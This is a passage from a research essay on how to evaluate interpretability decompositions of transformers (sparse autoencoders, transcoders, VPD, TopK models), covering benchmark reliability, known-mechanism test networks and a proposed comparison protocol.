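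Pre-decomposed models need the same control. An untrained transformer with TopK neurons would show how much of a high AutoInterp score comes from allowing only a few neurons to be active. Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison includes trained dense models and random guessing, but not an untrained sparse model.

Scores also vary when nothing about the parts has changed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the test, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is statistically reliable:

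smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation of the five scores

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text from 5 latents, 113 data sets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| AutoInterp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classifying text from 1 latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

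In the last two tests, researchers remove latents and measure the effect. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that has learned to associate doctors with men, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether other classifiers still work. Based on the table, one SAE could score almost twice as high as another on this test without the difference being reliable evidence that it was better.

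A more basic problem is that both tests can score SAEs as getting worse with training. Chanin tracked four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens, and their scores on both tests fell when the test removed 500 latents. On spurious correlation removal, scores fell for two of the four SAEs even at the standard setting of 10 latents.

Chanin then trained four similar versions of one SAE design, each with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished differences between the versions from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best with each seed. The metrics' rankings of the versions were also barely correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed more. A researcher who trains each version once and picks the highest score may therefore choose a version that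 scored best only because of its seed.

These results don't undermine every comparison. TopK neurons had an AutoInterp score of 0.866 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91) and dense neurons had 0.605 (0.55 to 0.65), a difference much larger than the uncertainty in either score. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. AutoInterp was among the less noisy tests in Chanin's study, yet Heap and colleagues showed that a similar kind of score can fail to reflect whether the underlying model has learned anything.

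### Networks with known mechanisms

The most direct way to check a decomposition is to test it on a network whose parts are already known. Tracr compiles a short human-written program into a transformer's weights, so the researcher knows which components carry out each step and can see whether the decomposition finds them. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits, so their weights look more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's do.

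Such networks are good at exposing failures, because a method that can't find the steps of a ten-line program is unlikely to find the mechanisms of a language model. Success is less informative, partly because compiled networks tend to keep their variables separate and so have little of the superposition that makes real networks hard to divide. When a model is trained to follow one circuit, that circuit is treated as the correct answer, so a method may score worse for finding a different division that describes the network equally well. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that toy models with hand-written tasks don't process natural language, so it is unclear how far the results carry over.

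Researchers can also check the tests themselves by generating artificial activations from a known list of features. Chanin used 16,384 features, some arranged in hierarchies so that a specific feature could be active only if a more general one was. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature. Chanin also included SAEs with random weights and a perfect one built from the true features. When spurious correlation removal used a large number of latents, SAEs closer to the true features tended to score lower. This approach can't check AutoInterp, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

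The settings of an artificial test can also determine which method scores best. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. A comparison at a single level of sparsity could therefore make the same method look good or bad, depending on the level chosen.

Korznikov and colleagues' TopK model is a compromise between artificial data and an ordinary language model, because it learned from text but its neurons can serve as known parts. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of its five layers, giving each the correct number of latents (8,192) and the correct number of active ones. For each real neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output direction.

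| Method | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the real output directions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and against other SAE designs, with three seeds for each. This is good evidence that a layer's input helps to identify its parts. However, the test favors the transcoder, because this layer has almost exactly the form of a transcoder, so a transcoder could in principle copy it perfectly.

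The transcoder's errors are therefore the more interesting result. It had the right form, was given the right number of parts, and reproduced the layer's output with an error of 1%, but its directions scored only 0.709 for their match to the real ones. A set of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score roughly 0.24. Someone working on an ordinary model wouldn't know the right number of parts, and would probably take a 1% error as success.

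Researchers could also use known mechanisms to compare the two approaches directly. For example, they could train two networks on the synthetic tasks of Mittal and colleagues, one with built-in modules and one without, and decompose the second after training. They could then score both sets of parts against the same list of rules.

### A protocol

A comparison on real text needs at least three models trained on the same data: a pre-decomposed model, a dense model that reaches the same loss, and a dense model trained with the same compute. Researchers would decompose both dense models with transcoders and VPD. They would also apply these methods to the pre-decomposed model, because each of its built-in parts may still contain several mechanisms.

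For each decomposition, researchers would report the loss at several levels of sparsity, along with how many parts are active, how many numbers those parts hold, and how many bits are needed to identify them. The total compute would include training, decomposition and failed tuning runs. The baselines would be the dense models' own neurons, random parts, and parts from untrained models. Where a test uses labelled examples, such as texts marked as French or English, researchers should also train a classifier directly on the original activations, using the same labels.

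Both kinds of decomposition have to be tested with the same ablations. Gao and colleagues found that activation patching gave better scores than replacing nodes with their averages, but produced less complete circuits. In their task of tracking whether a variable is a set or a string, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. A fair test would use average values, random masks and the same number of adversarial search steps for every model. It would also include edits that should have no effect, and random edits of the same size as the real ones.

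Researchers would then keep the parts and their descriptions unchanged and test them on a new kind of text. They would also repeat the whole comparison with new seeds. They would need to retrain the dense models too, because a new seed gives a pre-decomposed model new weights as well as new parts. Five runs on each side would reduce the smallest difference they could reliably detect by a factor of about 2.2, if the runs vary about as much as single scores do.

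The last test is a practical task chosen in advance, such as predicting where a model will fail. Two groups could have the same amount of time for the task, one using built-in parts and the other a post-hoc decomposition. Comparing them with a third group that sees only the model's outputs would show whether either decomposition helped.

Researchers have already carried out several pieces of this protocol:

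| Part of the protocol | Carried out | Missing from that work |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Gao and colleagues, on loss; Korznikov and colleagues, on loss and width | The same tests on learned parts of the dense models |
| Matched counts and training targets | Bushnaq and colleagues, for VPD and transcoders | Equal compute; pre-decomposed models |
| Random baselines | Heap and colleagues, with random transformers; Chanin, with random SAEs on artificial data | Untrained pre-decomposed models |
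| Adversarial ablations | Bushnaq and colleagues, for VPD | The same search on built-in parts |
| New text | Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, for single weights | Post-hoc decompositions on the same text |
| Several seeds | Bushnaq and colleagues, with five per method | New seeds for the original model |
| Practical task | Gao and colleagues, predicting bracket errors; Bushnaq and colleagues, editing emoticons | One task for both approaches |

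The easiest next step would probably be to use Korznikov and colleagues' models, which are public and have only five layers. Their TopK model and their dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer already have about the same loss. Researchers could apply transcoders and VPD to the dense model, then run the same AutoInterp and ablation tests on the parts they find and on the TopK neurons. All 35 models share one random seed, so researchers would then have to train new copies of both models to check whether the result holds for other seeds.
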